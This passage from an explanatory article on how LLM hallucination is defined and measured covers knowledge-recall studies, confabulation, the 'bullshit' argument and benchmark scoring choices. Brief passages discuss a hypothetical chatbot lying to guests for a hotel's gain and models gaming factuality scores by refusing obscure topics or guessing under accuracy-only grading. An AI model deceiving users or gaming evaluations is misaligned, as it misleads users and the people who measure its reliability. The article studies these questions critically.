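Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% in the smallest to 23% in the largest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models tested, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11% to 12% when they could write out their working first, which the researchers call thinking.

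Rare facts were mostly stored too. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Without thinking, it could recall only 85% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and 63% of those from the least visited. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except in multiple-choice form, where they could recognise the right answer.

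However, the test for whether a fact is stored is more lenient than the test for whether it is known. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model that always names the Boardwalk but can't name Oasis when given the Boardwalk therefore has a recall failure, even though half its answers are right. The passage might also help a model to guess, though Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts and turned thinking off for this part. Wikipedia is also widely used as training text, so models have probably stored much less from obscure documents.

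Even so, the results weaken the estimate that nine in ten of Llama's errors came from missing knowledge. Llama 3.1 is much smaller than GPT-5 and has probably stored less, but it might well have recalled some of the facts it missed six times if it had been given the right passage first.

### Errors made with high certainty

A model can be confident in a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call such errors CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". An error counts as CHOKE if the model passes the six-answer test but then, with certainty above a threshold, answers wrongly when the prompt is slightly different, such as one in which a child asks for help with a school project.

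The researchers measure certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers over different meanings. They set the threshold where it best separates right answers from wrong ones:

T* = the t that minimises (wrong answers with certainty above t + right answers with certainty below t)

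Between 10% and 40% of errors despite knowledge were above the threshold. *HACK* repeated the work with 56 more natural prompts and found 9% to 43%. The word "certain" overstates what this test requires, since the threshold for the base Mistral model was only 0.5 in one setting. The version of Mistral trained to follow instructions provides better evidence of certainty, because about 20% of its errors in that setting had a probability of 0.9 or more.

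CHOKE errors also tend to recur across prompts. With the basic Mistral model on TriviaQA, the sets of CHOKE errors from two different prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. CHOKE errors are probably a small share of all errors, around 1% to 4% if errors despite knowledge make up about a tenth, as in the Llama example. But a system that abstains only when it is uncertain will still make them.

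### Confabulation

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a narrower class of error called confabulation. A confabulation is a claim that is "both wrong and arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that the claim depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines the draws in sampling. In their example, a model given the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong.

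The definition is meant to exclude three kinds of error: consistent mistakes learned from bad training data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. The model that learned that Sydney is the capital therefore doesn't confabulate, however often it is wrong. The model that never learned the capital confabulates if it names Sydney, Melbourne and Perth on different attempts, but not if it always guesses Sydney because Sydney is the most famous city.

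Some later authors include a cause in their definition of confabulation. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, write that it occurs when a model answers "despite lacking sufficient knowledge". This differs from defining confabulations as wrong and arbitrary answers, because a model that gives Canberra the highest probability as Australia's capital arguably has the knowledge, but sampling can still produce a wrong and arbitrary answer.

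CHOKE errors are hard to classify as arbitrary or not. They tend to persist when the same prompt is repeated, but a small change of wording can remove them. They are arbitrary if wording is an irrelevant detail, but a test that changes only the random seed won't find them. *Bold Claims or Self-Doubt?* (2025) judges a model's confidence by how often it repeats an answer, and uses this to divide factual errors into "overconfident" and "unaware" ones.

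### The argument for "bullshit"

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater think that all this talk of what a model knows starts from the wrong picture. Their 2024 paper, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* introduces alongside a passage from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, argues roughly as follows:

1. Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. It need not be false.
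2. Developers design language models to produce text that resembles human writing, by estimating likely continuations. True sentences are often likely ones, but the design aims at likelihood and not at truth.
3. A model either has intentions or has none. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, its design suggests that it aims to be convincing, not accurate.
4. Either way, the model is indifferent to truth. A rock is indifferent too, but a model produces meaningful sentences that look like assertions.
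5. The output of language models is therefore bullshit.

Hicks and his co-authors call this "soft" bullshit because it doesn't require an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They suggest more tentatively that, because ChatGPT's designers made it seem like an ordinary conversation partner, it may also produce "hard" bullshit, which does require such an intention.

If the argument works, it applies to the correct answer, "Canberra", as much as to the wrong one, "Sydney". Its authors accept this, but then "bullshit" can't replace "hallucination" as a name for errors, or distinguish their causes. Calling a model indifferent is also questionable, because indifference in a person is an attitude and a program might have no attitudes at all. Fisher (2024) points out in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that the philosophical accounts of bullshit assume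 that bullshitters have mental states.

Another reply is that models carry some information about whether their own answers are correct. Farquhar and colleagues tested two ways of extracting it and averaged the results over 30 combinations of models and tasks. The first uses the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked about its own answer, and it had an AUROC of 0.698. The second applies a probe (a small classifier) to the final hidden state, and it had an AUROC of 0.687. Both beat guessing but are far from reliable. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) found a related signal in hidden states before the answer begins. It also found that models sometimes give a wrong answer even though they had given substantial probability to the right one.

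This evidence alone doesn't refute the argument. A person can know the truth and not care about it, so a defender could say that a model that has the right answer and gives another is the perfect bullshitter. The steering and prompting results are harder to reconcile with the argument, because they suggest that the stored information can influence what the model writes. Developers also train models to be truthful, though Farquhar and colleagues describe this training as only partially successful. The second premise therefore fits the initial training on web text better than it fits a finished chatbot, and total indifference to truth seems too strong a description.

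### Hallucination and lying

On the traditional philosophical account, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to get someone else to believe it. A hallucination requires neither that belief nor that intention. A lie also doesn't have to be false. If a model that had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia said "Canberra" in order to mislead, it would be lying, even though Canberra is the capital.

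*HACK* uses a distinction from a 2021 paper by Evans and colleagues, who call an answer dishonest if it departs from the model's internal "beliefs" and non-truthful if it is wrong. Simhi and colleagues class errors despite knowledge as dishonest, but their experiments don't establish this. The six-answer test shows that a model can produce the right answer under one prompt, but not that it believed that answer while giving a wrong one under another. It also doesn't test for an intention to deceive.

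To be evidence of lying, false answers would have to follow a pattern that random error wouldn't explain. For example, a hotel's chatbot might tell guests that the pool is open but tell staff that it is closed, so that the false answer depends on who is asking and what the hotel stands to gain. Even then, if the hotel had instructed the chatbot to answer this way, the intention to deceive might be the hotel's.

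### Why the cause might matter

All four models equally mislead a tourist who books a trip to Sydney to see Parliament House. This is a serious objection to putting causes into the definition, especially because a reader who sees a single answer can't tell which failure produced it.

The usual reply is that the remedies differ. If the model never learned the fact, it needs a document to consult, or it should abstain, and telling it to be accurate does little. If it learned the fact but can't recall it, time to think may help. Calderon and colleagues found that in models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of stored facts that the model couldn't recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of facts that it hadn't stored. If the model recalls the fact but gives another answer, more training text about Australia probably won't help, and changing the prompt or the later rounds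 of training is more likely to work. If it learned a falsehood, asking again will only produce "Sydney" again, so someone has to correct the training data or supply a source that overrides it.

The reply gives developers a good reason to investigate causes, but it doesn't show that the definition of hallucination has to include them. Access to an accurate encyclopedia could help all four models, whatever caused their errors. A benchmark can count all four answers as errors and label the likely cause separately, as long as it also states which test of knowledge it used.

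## Counting unsupported claims in long answers

A one-word answer like "Sydney" is right or wrong as a whole, but a long answer usually mixes true statements with false ones. Most benchmarks therefore break the answer into claims, check each claim against a reference and add up the results. The score depends on choices made at every step, so two benchmarks can rank the same answers in opposite orders even when neither contains an error.

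### From a sentence to a score

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Jørn Utzon, a Danish architect, won the competition to design the Sydney Opera House in 1955 with some beautiful drawings." The standard procedure for scoring this sentence has five steps:

1. Split the text into claims: Utzon was Danish; Utzon was an architect; Utzon won the competition to design the Sydney Opera House; Utzon won that competition in 1955; Utzon's drawings were beautiful. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so words like "he" and "it" give way to names.
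2. Drop whatever nobody can check, which here is the opinion about the drawings.
3. Look for evidence on each remaining claim in a supplied document, an encyclopedia or the web.
4. Judge each claim against the evidence. The competition opened in 1955, but Utzon didn't win it until 1957, so the claim about the date is unsupported.
5. Combine the verdicts. The evidence supports three of the four claims, so the sentence scores 75%.

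In most current benchmarks, a language model does the splitting and judging, and often writes the search queries too.

### Three ways to add up the errors

If an answer has n claims and u of them are unsupported, its claim precision is

claim precision = (n − u) / n

Two other measures describe a whole set of answers:

errors per answer = unsupported claims / answers

any-error rate = answers with at least one unsupported claim / answers

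Researchers use "hallucination rate" both for the share of claims that are unsupported (1 − precision) and for the any-error rate, so the figure means little without its denominator. Two invented answers show how far the measures can diverge:

| | Claims | Unsupported | Precision | Errors | Any error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 2 | 80% | 2 | yes |
| Answer B | 40 | 4 | 90% | 4 | yes |

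B has higher precision, A has fewer errors, and the two tie on the any-error measure. Which answer is better depends on how the reader will use it. A reader looking up one detail is more likely to get a correct one from B, but a reader who plans to publish the whole text has four errors to find in B and only two in A.

The any-error rate penalizes long answers especially heavily. If every claim had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with 10 claims would contain at least one error 40% of the time, and one with 40 claims 87% of the time. The effect is probably smaller in practice, because errors tend to cluster when one early mistake causes several later ones. None of the three measures records which error came first.

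Precision can be calculated in two ways. Pooling all 50 claims from answers A and B gives 44/50, or 88%. Averaging the two answers' scores gives 85%, because the short answer then counts as much as the long one.

The same disagreement appears in real data. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results on real ChatGPT requests, compares four of the company's older models:

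| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

o3 has a very slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o, but a slightly higher share of responses with a major error. o3 also gives about one more correct claim per response. If the first column pools all claims, o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims per response and GPT-4o about 1.0. These gaps are small and could be noise. gpt-5-thinking has the fewest errors on every measure, so the choice of measure matters most when two models are close.

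OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a stricter response-level rate, which counts responses with any factual error, not only major ones. It also uses a harder set of conversations, in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors. OpenAI expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in ordinary use. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the specific error that a user had flagged. But if some of the flagged answers came from Sol, part of Astra's advantage may come from the selection, because choosing conversations by their errors puts the models that made those errors at a disadvantage.

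### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, the best-known form of the claim-by-claim method. They asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, split the biographies into short "atomic facts" and checked each one against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58%, meaning that Wikipedia supported an average of 58% of the claims in each biography. The average leaves out requests that a model declines, so a model can raise its score by refusing to write about obscure people.

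A year later Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google replaced Wikipedia with web search in a program called SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). They published it with LongFact, a collection of questions that call for long answers. As *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a model extracts self-contained claims from an answer and checks them one at a time. For each claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches it decides whether the results support the claim.

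According to Fan and colleagues, most work on long answers still uses SAFE, but the LongFact questions have become too easy. They cite OpenAI's finding that the GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% on LongFact even without web access. The questions cover well-documented topics, and models do worse on subjects that have no Wikipedia page.

VeriScore, which Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer published in 2024, repaired the second step by extracting only claims that someone could verify. Much of what chatbots write is advice, opinion or explanation, and a program that turns every sentence into claims will produce some that a search engine can't confirm. Suppose an answer has 10 factual claims, 2 of them unsupported, along with 5 pieces of advice. If the program treats the advice as claims and finds no evidence for it, the share of unsupported claims rises from 20% to 47%.

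### Tests with a supplied document

Checking claims doesn't require a web search if the benchmark supplies the reference text. In Google's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, a model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that it must answer from that document alone. Three judge models from different companies decide whether the answer addresses the request and whether the document supports everything in it. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim, so the score is the share of answers that pass, not the share of claims that are supported.

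Its successor, the FACTS Leaderboard of December 2025, combines an updated version of this test with tests of memory, web search and answering questions about images. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-generated summary of the paper, reported that the best models get facts wrong about a third of the time. This overstates the result, because a model can also lose points by giving an incomplete answer or declining to answer. The combined score also mixes faithfulness to a document with factuality, and a developer would want to see the two separately.

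Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents, has run a leaderboard since 2023 that ranks models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Its original judge is HHEM, a small model trained to score whether a text supports a summary. HHEM scores the summary as a whole, without first splitting it into claims. Vectara later replaced the original documents with a larger and harder set, explaining that the old one had "served its purpose". A model's hallucination rate can therefore rise between the two versions without the model getting worse.

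### HalluHard

HalluHard tests longer conversations, in which the model has to supply its own references. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 about coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation has three answers. Every question outside coding comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

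Fan and colleagues share Bang and colleagues' definition of hallucination, and they use citations to apply it without searching a model's training data. The judge checks whether the cited source exists and is correctly described, and whether it supports what the model attributes to it. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails.

In the paper's example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, and says the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the reference is correct, but SimpleQA's creators wanted questions whose answers don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

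The judge plans its searches, up to five per claim, and stops when it has enough evidence. Unlike SAFE, it opens the sources, including PDFs, and selects up to about 1,500 words of the most relevant passages. If it still can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can browse the web freely. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three cited domains and sampled five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per domain. The hallucination rate is the share of sampled claims that fail this check.

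Coding answers rarely cite anything, so there the judge looks for packages or functions that don't exist and fails the whole response if it finds one. Two of the strongest models in the paper, both since replaced by newer versions, had these rates:

| Domain (what the rate counts) | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
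| Legal (claims) | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research (claims) | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical (claims) | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding (responses) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The average combines shares of claims with a share of responses, which are different quantities. Without the coding row, the gap between the two models with web search grows from 8 percentage points to 15.

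Web search helped a good deal in research and medicine, but GPT-5.2-thinking did slightly worse with it on legal cases, and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on coding. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2-thinking's from 28.1% to 6.4%. Misdescribed content was harder to fix, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5 but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

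Fan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because GPT cited more research papers, which the models could find but couldn't open as PDFs, while Claude cited more encyclopedia-style pages. If so, a model can lower its rate by citing sources that are easier to read, even though a researcher might prefer the paper.

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The model's input includes its earlier answers, and between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in first answers reappeared later. Rates fell in coding, probably because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing one function.

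Extra reasoning had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues note that more reasoning produces longer answers with more claims, and so more chances to err. That would raise the number of errors, but the share of claims that are wrong rises only if the added claims are more likely to be wrong than the rest.

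These rates don't measure how often the models state falsehoods. A true claim counts as hallucinated if its citation is wrong, and the judge may miss a false claim with no citation because it extracts only claims that come with a reference.

### Splitting and searching

The sentence about Utzon scored 75% because the program split "a Danish architect" into two claims. If the program counts the phrase as one claim, two of three claims are supported, and the score is 67%. If it also counts "won the competition in 1955" as one claim, the score drops to 50%, although the sentence and its error are the same. Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates if the same program splits all the answers, but the way it splits them may still favor some writing styles over others.

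Splitting answers into small claims also rewards padding. If the chatbot added that the Sydney Opera House is in Sydney and is a building, its score would rise from 75% to 83%. Zhengping Jiang and colleagues showed in 2024 that obvious or repeated claims can inflate scores such as FActScore. They proposed a filter, Core, that selects claims that are informative and distinct from one another. The filter makes padding less useful but doesn't determine how much information one claim should contain.

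Splitting a response into claims can also remove the context that makes a claim true. Fan and colleagues found this in coding, where a response may define a function and then use it. A judge that sees only the line using the function searches the web, finds no such function and reports a hallucination. They therefore have the judge read the entire response, which solves the problem but no longer gives a count of the errors in it.

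The same example involves a second fault, which is treating a claim as false because evidence for it is missing. SAFE is prone to this because its search service returns only short snippets of each page, which may leave out the table or footnote that supports a claim. SAFE may then mark a true claim as unsupported. It can also accept a false claim when a snippet is ambiguous. The obvious fix is to open the full source, but HalluHard's judge can still miss the relevant passage when it cuts a long paper down to 1,500 words.

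HalluHard leaves out Gemini with web search because its judge couldn't open the links that Google's search service returned. Counting claims as hallucinated because their links wouldn't open would have penalized the model for a technical limit of the test. The judge labels technical failures separately, and the hallucination rate includes only verifiable claims. Excluding unverifiable claims is better than calling them false, but it could make a model look more accurate than it is if those claims are the most likely to be wrong.

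### How far automatic judges agree with people

Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. Paid annotators who work quickly are therefore a weak standard, although the researchers were also judging their own program.

The check for HalluHard was smaller but more careful. Two postgraduate students extracted and judged more than 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions, which took about 10 hours because they had to understand the papers first. The table gives their agreement with each other and the agreement of three automatic judges with the labels that the students settled on together:

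| Comparison | Is the reference right? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Student and student | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search and students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge did best on the harder question, at about a third of the cost of the OpenAI model. But the sample was so small that it led the OpenAI model by only about four claims and SAFE by about seven. Its verdicts differed from the students' on roughly one claim in eight. If most of those differences were in the same direction, the hallucination rates could be off by several percentage points. The ranking of models would be more reliable, since the same judge grades them all, but the students checked only one of the four domains.

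Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, ran a broader comparison. They tested six kinds of automatic metric on four datasets of dialogue and question answering, using 37 models from five families. The simplest metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, and the most elaborate ask GPT-4 for a verdict or combine several other metrics. Two of the datasets, Begin and HaluEval, contain existing responses that already have hallucination labels, and the researchers used five subsets of these to measure agreement with human judgement:

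| Metric | Method | Average | Range over the five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | asks the model whether the response hallucinates | 0.74 | 0.66–0.84 |
| Ensemble | combines the other five metrics in this table | 0.72 | 0.42–0.96 |
| Q² | turns the response into questions and compares the source's answers | 0.68 | 0.54–0.82 |
| Critic | classifier trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.49–0.83 |
| K-BertScore | similarity of meaning between response and source | 0.65 | 0.43–0.83 |
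| UniEval consistency | model trained to score factual agreement | 0.50 | 0.36–0.65 |

Guessing scores about 0.5. The figures for GPT-4 and Critic use a different statistic from the others, so the small gap between GPT-4 and the ensemble means little. GPT-4's advantage is that it stayed well above guessing on all five subsets. Critic beat GPT-4 on two of the three dialogue subsets from Begin, which resemble Critic's training data, but did about as well as guessing on HaluEval. The ensemble had the two highest scores, 0.96 and 0.93, but scored only 0.42 on another subset.

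An unbalanced dataset can also make a useless metric look good. On two subsets of Begin, K-BertScore and the UniEval metric labelled every response as a hallucination, which was usually correct because most of those responses did contain hallucinations. Kulkarni and colleagues call this a "mirage". The metrics also scored refusals differently. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them poor K-BertScores, since a refusal doesn't resemble the source, but good scores from GPT-4 and Critic.

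Kulkarni and colleagues used new output from the 37 models to see how the metrics responded to changes such as model size. Only the scores GPT-4 gave consistently improved as models grew. This fits the usual expectation that larger models hallucinate less, but the new output has no human labels to confirm it. The study also doesn't cover summaries or the splitting of long answers, and newer models have replaced GPT-4. It is good evidence that word overlap and small classifiers don't transfer well between tasks, but weaker evidence about today's judges.

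Another fix is to show the judge examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, which Vectara uses for a newer leaderboard. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) People mark the hallucinations in several models' summaries of an article. When a new model summarises the same article, the judge gets those marked summaries as a guide. FaithJudge agreed with human judgement notably better than earlier automatic methods. But it needs human labels for every article, and the examples may help less if newer models make different kinds of mistakes.

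### What an answer leaves out

A model can reach 100% precision by stating one safe fact. LongFact therefore comes with a measure that also rewards length, up to a chosen number of claims K. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones,

precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K set to 20, answer A has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 8/20, or 0.4, for a score of 0.53. Answer B has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, for a score of 0.95. With K set to 8, A's recall is also 1 and its score rises to 0.89. The result therefore depends on how much detail the evaluator thinks a reader wants. The formula also doesn't distinguish essential facts from minor ones, so an answer about the building's history could omit Utzon's resignation and still get full recall by listing the dimensions of the halls.

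HalluHard doesn't measure recall. Fan and colleagues argue that precision can look better when a model makes fewer, less informative claims, and that sampling five claims from every answer reduces this problem. Sampling stops long answers from dominating the average, but it doesn't reward a model for saying more. A cautious answer with five safe claims would still score higher than a thorough one with forty claims and a few mistakes.

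FACTS Grounding guards against empty answers by checking whether each one addresses the request. A more thorough method is to have an expert list what a good answer must contain, so that a judge can check for each item as well as for unsupported claims. Writing such lists takes expert time, and each list works for only one task.

### Trivial and serious errors

Claim precision gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong publication year. OpenAI's chart partly corrects for this by reporting responses with a major error. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* goes further and gives no credit for work that contains even one material hallucination.

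The benchmark uses 120 private legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. In a similar public task, an agent reads the contracts of a company that is up for sale and reports which ones a change of owner would affect. Three judge models (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) check the work against a list of criteria and look for hallucinations by comparing it with the source documents. A hallucination is material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point, and minor if it is a real error that probably wouldn't affect the legal interpretation. The score for a task is

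score = 0 if the work contains a material hallucination; otherwise, the share of judges who find that it meets every criterion

Artificial Analysis added the rule after Harvey's studies with legal professionals found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which work lawyers preferred. The rule gives minor errors no weight and treats one material error as seriously as ten. These were some of the results in early December 2026:

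| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (High) | 92.5% | 0.03 | 13.3% |
| Muse Wonder (Max) | 95.1% | 0.89 | 10.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model in the top fifteen but ranked tenth, very likely because of its material hallucinations. A benchmark that scored only the criteria would have ranked it first.

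Scores can be low even when hallucinations spoil few tasks. Astra for Law averages 0.03 material hallucinations per task, so the rule can have voided at most about 3% of its tasks. It lost most of its points because a judge gives no credit for work that misses even one criterion.

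## Scoring short factual questions and the choice of denominator

When a question has one short right answer, graders don't have to split a long reply into claims. They compare the reply with the reference answer and grade it once. But a model can also reply that it doesn't know, and researchers disagree on how to count those replies. The same set of replies can have an error rate of 12% or 57%, depending on the denominator.

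### Correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted

In 2024 Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, adds a fourth grade, "partially correct". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the grades with a question about the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of "24.8" is correct and "28.0" is incorrect. "25" is partially correct, because the question asks for one decimal place. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a source, the question counts as not attempted.

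An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson and colleagues tested them on models from several leading companies to make sure they were hard enough. The models answer without web access and are instructed to answer only if confident, because it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had already published and others that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

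If c, i, p and a are the numbers of correct, incorrect, partial and not-attempted replies, the benchmark's three main measures are

accuracy = c / (c + i + p + a)

hallucination rate = i / (i + p + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + i + p + a)

The denominator for accuracy and the net score is the total number of questions, while the denominator for the hallucination rate is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

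### Three error rates from one set of replies

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the benchmark in early December 2026. Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists it with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at maximum effort. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable 5.2 got about 12% of all questions wrong. It did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, was 12/21, or about 57%.

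| Errors as a share of | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| answers the model gave | 12 / 91 | about 13% |
| replies that were not correct | 12 / 21 | about 57% |

These results are calculated from rounded figures, and rounding alone could put the hallucination rate anywhere from 51% to 63%. The middle row also assumes no partial answers, but including them would lower its value by only about a percentage point.

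Each row suits a different purpose. A company that plans to put a thousand similar questions to the model should expect about 120 wrong answers. For someone who already has an answer from the model, the chance that it is wrong is about 13%. A developer who wants to know whether the model admits ignorance needs the last row, which covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. But a user can't tell in advance which questions those are, so 57% is a poor guide to how far to trust a given answer.

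Some of these answers may have come from a different model, because the page lists the Fable 5.2 result with "default fallback". When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, the fallback mechanism sent questions flagged for safety to Claude Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks across the company's main set of benchmarks.

The first results, from November 2025, show how far the measures can diverge. Jackson and colleagues' paper and the launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), give the accuracy and hallucination rate of these four models, all since replaced. The share of questions answered wrongly follows by arithmetic, as do the net scores marked "about":

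| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to 120%, so they must have different denominators. Grok 4 had the same accuracy as GPT-5 but abstained or gave partial answers more often, so it made fewer errors. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model at launch, but it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

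### What a low hallucination rate can hide

LFM3-1.7B, a model with about 1.7 billion parameters, has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the current version, at 8%. The only models listed ahead of it are two of Google's Gemini 4 models, both at 4%. A small model that knows very little can reach such a rate by declining to answer most of the questions it doesn't know the answer to. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%.

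A small model may recognise its limits more easily than a large one. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be. A low hallucination rate is therefore a real achievement, but it has to be read alongside accuracy.

Partial answers also lower the rate, since they count in the denominator but not as errors. A model that answered "25" instead of the riskier "28.0" would lower its hallucination rate without getting any more questions right.

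The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) compared two Claude models on the original version of the benchmark. Fable 5.1 had a higher accuracy than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) and also a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. The shares of right and wrong answers therefore both increased by 1.8 percentage points, so the two models' net scores were level, but the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate makes the change look much worse.

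A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it makes no additional errors. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines to answer, and nothing else changed. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80% and its net score from 67 to 68, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%).

This fault affects Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. In the example, the new knowledge would add 0.10 points to the index through accuracy but remove about 0.14 through the hallucination rate. The loss is tiny, but a model shouldn't lose any points for giving correct answers in place of "I don't know", and it wouldn't under the net score.

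A model's rate can also vary with its effort setting. The results page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, while Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 11% on high effort, which lets the model do more reasoning before it answers. The extra reasoning might turn abstentions into correct answers and so shrink the denominator. But that alone would explain the difference only if the number of replies that weren't correct fell by more than half, so high effort probably led to more wrong answers too. A hallucination rate quoted without the effort setting is therefore incomplete, even if its denominator is clear.

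### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many benchmarks report only accuracy, which treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that this is one reason why models still hallucinate. The argument has four steps:

1. Under accuracy, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0.
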